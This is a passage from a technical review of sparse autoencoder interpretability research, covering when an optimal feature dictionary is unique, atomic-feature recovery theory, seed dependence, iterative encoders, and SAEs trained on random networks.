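*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a more general account of which features an optimal dictionary can contain, without assuming anything about how the data arose. Roughly, a set of latents is stable if, whenever one of them is inactive, the others still cover their full range of activations. Independent sparse features satisfy this condition. So do mutually exclusive categories, such as mammals and fish, as long as each is absent from at least half of the inputs. A strict parent and child fail it because "labrador" is never active when "dog" is inactive.

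Features that have no latent of their own also affect the optimal latents. For example, if the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "hedging".

With unlimited width, the optimum is even further from a list of features. Full red plus 0.8 of green has a length of 0.92 in the colour plane. A dictionary of primaries needs a total activation of 1.8 to represent it, while a single latent pointing in its direction needs only 0.92. A dedicated latent also lowers the total activation for any other input that activates two latents with different directions. Dorrell shows that, for a wide enough dictionary, one latent per data point is therefore an optimal solution, although points on the same ray from the decoder bias can share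 a latent and points very close to the bias need none. Real SAEs are far from this limit, since they train on billions of activation vectors and have at most millions of latents. But the result shows that making an SAE wider under this loss does not lead towards a final list of features.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and they apply to the L1 penalty. An SAE with a fixed limit on the number of active latents is not penalized for its total activation, so its optimum can be different. The theories that guarantee unique recovery use such a limit.

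### Classical conditions for a unique dictionary

Mathematicians studied dictionary learning long before anyone applied it to language models, and found three kinds of conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique.

The directions must be sufficiently distinct. If μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of them, a classical theorem guarantees that a code with k active entries is the only code that sparse for its vector whenever

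k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

This also limits how many latents can be active. In any set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.035, so the theorem covers at most 14 active latents. SAEs commonly use 40 or more. The theorem's limit is set by the worst case, so codes with 40 active latents may still be unique for most inputs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

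The restricted isometry property can allow more active entries. For a dictionary D, it requires every sparse code z to satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ. In other words, any small group of directions must be nearly perpendicular. In the colour plane, activating red and green with strength one gives ‖z‖² = 2 but ‖Dz‖² = 1, so δ is at least 0.5. Activating all three primaries gives a vector of zero, and the property fails completely. Checking the property for a real SAE is impractical because the number of possible groups is enormous. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore check only groups of latents that the data activate.

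The data must also combine the features in enough different ways and strengths. Leask and colleagues' example of colours and shapes shows why strength matters. The "blue square" latent can replace separate blue and square latents only if the two features always have the same relative strength. If their strengths vary independently, the latent matches only one ratio between them, and the SAE needs two active latents for the others.

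### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues use these conditions to defend the idea of a single correct list. They assume that the network has M basic features, which they call atoms, that each input uses at most K of them, and that the atoms' directions satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property. They also assume that the inputs include every combination of K atoms, with enough variation in strength. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can reconstruct every input exactly with fewer than K active entries, and any smaller dictionary that reconstructs every input exactly must use at least 2K active entries for some inputs.

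This is a strong uniqueness result, but to meet its conditions, real text would have to contain every possible combination of K atoms, including many that never occur together. The theorem also does not by itself rule out an alternative dictionary that has the same K but is wider than the true one, with more than M entries.

Their second result, the recovery principle, requires less. It covers dictionaries that are too small and reconstruct imperfectly, as real SAEs do. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary of m latents whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every atom for which

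pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C does not depend on m. The result assumes that every input has exactly K active atoms, that no atom almost always accompanies another, and that strengths vary smoothly over their whole range. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so a wider dictionary keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones. This would explain why frequently active latents agree better across seeds than rare ones do.

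The guarantee can be weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to i^(−α), the number of atoms that a dictionary of width m is guaranteed to recover is proportional to m^(1 − 1/α). With α = 2, this is proportional to the square root of m, so quadrupling the width only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations. If α is below 1, rare atoms are so common collectively that the formula guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full list of atoms. Michaud and colleagues measured slopes that correspond to α values of 0.74 and 0.57 for latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs. If the features of the models themselves have similar frequencies, the guarantee is of little use for them.

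Hierarchies violate the assumption about atoms that occur together, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate version of their result for them. In this version, each parent has two children, and exactly one is active whenever the parent is. The strengths of parent and child vary widely, and the child can be stronger than the parent, which prevents absorption. If the parent has a strength of 0.5 and the child a strength of 1, a child latent that fully absorbed the parent would add 1 of each. The reconstruction would then contain 0.5 too much of the parent, and the parent latent could not subtract the excess because its activation cannot be negative.

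Under these assumptions, a large enough dictionary has latents that activate on the same inputs as the parent and each child. Their decoder directions are still not unique, because if the parent latent is more active whenever the child is present, the child latent's decoder direction can subtract the excess without changing the reconstruction.

### Testing the theory

The theory predicts that many latents in a narrow dictionary should also appear in every wider one. Peng and colleagues tested this with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on 90 million text embeddings from two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In the two SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% and 69% of the latents had a counterpart in all five wider SAEs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This is strong evidence that widening a dictionary doesn't replace everything in it. However, these latents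 correspond to only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so the result provides little evidence about whether the rest is equally stable.

SAEs trained on different datasets also shared latents, with an overlap of 26% to 59%. Principal component analysis of the same data gave an overlap of at most 15%, and usually about 1%, so similarity between the datasets alone does not explain the shared latents.

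The most surprising prediction is that a parent latent lost to splitting should return in a much wider dictionary. In each SAE, Peng and colleagues chose the latent that best detected the letter "a" and measured how often it activated on inputs with four different beginnings.

| Width | Active latents per input | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
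| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the cases. At the largest width, the general latent covered nearly all of them again, and the specific latents remained. Peng and colleagues explain the middle stage as "molecules", sums of the parent and one child that the SAE learns when it has room for only a few latents per family. With more room, it can learn the parent and the children separately.

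The parent seems to have come back because the largest SAE was also allowed four times as many active latents. The dip disappeared when the narrower SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the widest ones. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. That fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption falls as L0 rises. It is harder to reconcile with SAEBench, where absorption worsened with width in dictionaries of up to a million latents, unless those SAEs all had too few active latents, and nobody knows the right number for a language model.

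These experiments covered only embedding models. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream, where researchers have measured most of the faults, a natural next test.

### Whether training reaches the best dictionary

Training with different seeds gives different dictionaries. If one dictionary were uniquely best, at most one of these differing runs could have found it, so seed dependence is evidence against the third premise. Alternatively, several dictionaries may be equally good, in which case the second premise is false instead.

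Artificial data can distinguish between these explanations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features with random directions, about 20 of them active per input. Each SAE had the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

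TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features. The other designs were far from the best solution, because they left about a third of the variance unexplained, while the true dictionary with an ideal encoder would leave none. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

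The advantage shrank when some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs 7–9%, nearly all of them the most frequent, even though every SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Matryoshka SAEs, rather than TopK, recovered features most accurately in *SynthSAEBench*, whose data, unlike the data here, contained hierarchies.

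### Why one pass through the encoder may not be enough

An ordinary SAE encoder computes each pre-activation directly from the input, regardless of which other latents are active. It can therefore produce the wrong code even when the dictionary is right. In the colour plane, no encoder direction gives the ideal outputs for red, which are 1 on pure red and 0 on pure green and pure blue. The three arrows add up to zero, so the three outputs must too. A direction that gives 1 on red and 0 on green must therefore give −1 on blue. It gives the correct value for red in mixtures of red and green, but full red with half of blue gives 0.5 instead of 1.

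Older sparse coding methods avoid this by repeatedly correcting their first estimate. In the earlier example of full red plus 0.8 of green, each step adjusts the activations for the overlap between the latents that were active in the previous step. If activations must be positive and at most two latents can be active, the estimates are as follows.

| Step | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
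| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Nelson and colleagues gave an SAE a similar encoder with five steps, in which training sets the size of the corrections. They also used AbsTopK, an existing rule that keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. They added a penalty that pushes latents that might be active together towards being perpendicular, as the restricted isometry property requires.

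They measure repeatability in the codes as well as the dictionary, because a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. With the three primaries as the dictionary, dark red and salmon have the same vector, so two encoders could describe that vector with different active latents and be equally accurate. They measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of matched latents active in both SAEs on an input divided by the number active in either.

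The next table shows results for artificial data with 4,096 features in random directions and for layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Design | Artificial: dictionary similarity | Artificial: overlap | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: overlap | Pythia: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
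| With the penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With five encoder steps | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On the artificial data, the full design is almost perfectly repeatable. The five-step encoder is needed for stable codes, although the dictionary is stable without it. TopK's poor result on this data is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the artificial features had negative as well as positive strengths.

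The results for Pythia are less encouraging. The TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, close to the 0.80 that Song and colleagues found for the same model. But only about 23 of the 40 latents active on each input matched between runs (an overlap of 0.398). AbsTopK raised the number to about 31. The five-step encoder gave the lowest error but the least repeatable SAE. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, but the same result would appear if Pythia's activations had no unique sparse dictionary, since a more capable encoder could then reach a low error in more ways.

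AbsTopK's benefit also depends on the data. In the colour plane, red plus green gives the same vector as a negative amount of blue. If at most two primaries are active, each vector has only one set of positive activations, but this is no longer true if activations can also be negative.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both have very low error on almost every input, both nearly satisfy the restricted isometry property on the groups of latents that occur, and the codes are varied enough. The last condition requires, among other things, that every latent have two inputs that share it and no other latent. A faithful dictionary for a strict hierarchy cannot meet this requirement, because any two inputs that share the child latent also share the parent. An absorbed dictionary can, because its parent and child latents are never active together.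 The theorem could therefore guarantee that every run finds the same absorbed dictionary, but it requires much lower error than the SAEs for Pythia achieved.

### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

Plausible explanations are often the main evidence that latents represent a network's features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this evidence in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each model. One version had the random weights from before training, and another had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. Some random versions kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. In a separate control, the researchers gave the trained model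 fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurred.

For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen latents, then judged whether the tokens marked in a text fitted each explanation. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

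This is probably because text is already sparse and meaningful before a network processes it. A random network still gives the same token the same embedding each time, and its layers may preserve enough of that information for an SAE to find. Latents from random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features would. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely comparing SAEs with ones trained on random networks and measuring how abstract their latents are.

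The control shows that a good explanation can describe a regularity of the text, whether or not the network learned to use it. It does not show that latents from trained networks are artefacts. However, scores separated trained and random networks better in the smallest Pythia models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' results for one-layer transformers. SAEs also recovered much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Repeatability can also distinguish trained from random networks better than explanations do, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2.

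Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and froze the encoder at its starting values in another. In a third, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, such restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts in the model.

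The restriction on decoder directions is severe. Suppose two latents from different seeds start in perpendicular directions, and both move as far as they can towards the same feature, which is perpendicular to both starts. Each reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, so their similarity to each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and they would count as different under the usual threshold of 0.7. Standard scores can therefore be high even when the decoder directions still mostly reflect the random start. But each restricted SAE still trained part of its weights, so the result does not mean that a completely random SAE would do equally well.

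### What researchers want from SAEs

Researchers who accept these results disagree about what to do next. Leask and colleagues advise matching the dictionary's width to the task, which treats the dictionary as a tool. On this view, two different dictionaries can both be useful. This approach works well for generating hypotheses to test separately, but not for claiming that a feature is absent. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier paper, with some of the same authors, whose title recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones.

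Song and colleagues think it is too early to give up on finding a canonical set of features. They argue that researchers should first make dictionaries consistent across runs, which a canonical set requires, and only then address completeness and indivisibility. Consistency also helps when an SAE is trained on private data. Outsiders cannot inspect the data, but a latent that recurs in every run is less likely to be an accident of a single run.

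Nelson and colleagues go further and call repeatability a bare minimum for some uses. They argue that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. This is true of claims about how the network computes its output, but two different dictionaries can both describe an activation vector exactly. Deciding between them requires evidence about which directions later layers use, which repeatability does not provide.

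The findings of Gerasimov and colleagues and of Bhalla and colleagues suggest using units larger than single latents. If a subspace recurs while its individual latents change, researchers could report the subspace and treat the latents as one possible set of axes for it. This suits concepts such as colour or date, for which a position in the subspace is more informative than a list of labels. It is less practical for the unstable latents in GPT-2, which together span the equivalent of several hundred dimensions. Researchers would have to divide such a large subspace into smaller parts to interpret it, and the division might again depend on the seed.

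Peng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion and recommend larger SAEs with more active latents. They expect mixed latents to separate into stable features as both the SAE's size and the number of active latents (L0) increase, even without a hierarchy built into the design. Their results make this worth testing on language models, but if L0 grows too large, the code will no longer be sparse enough to interpret or to guarantee uniqueness.

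Others doubt that sparse sums of fixed directions are the right description of a network's activations. Korznikov and colleagues point to recent studies in which SAEs performed poorly on practical tasks, and Leask and colleagues suggest looking for canonical units with other methods. Dorrell hopes for tools whose assumptions better match how networks represent information, including hierarchies. He argues that researchers first need ways to separate what an SAE imposes on the activations from what the network represents.
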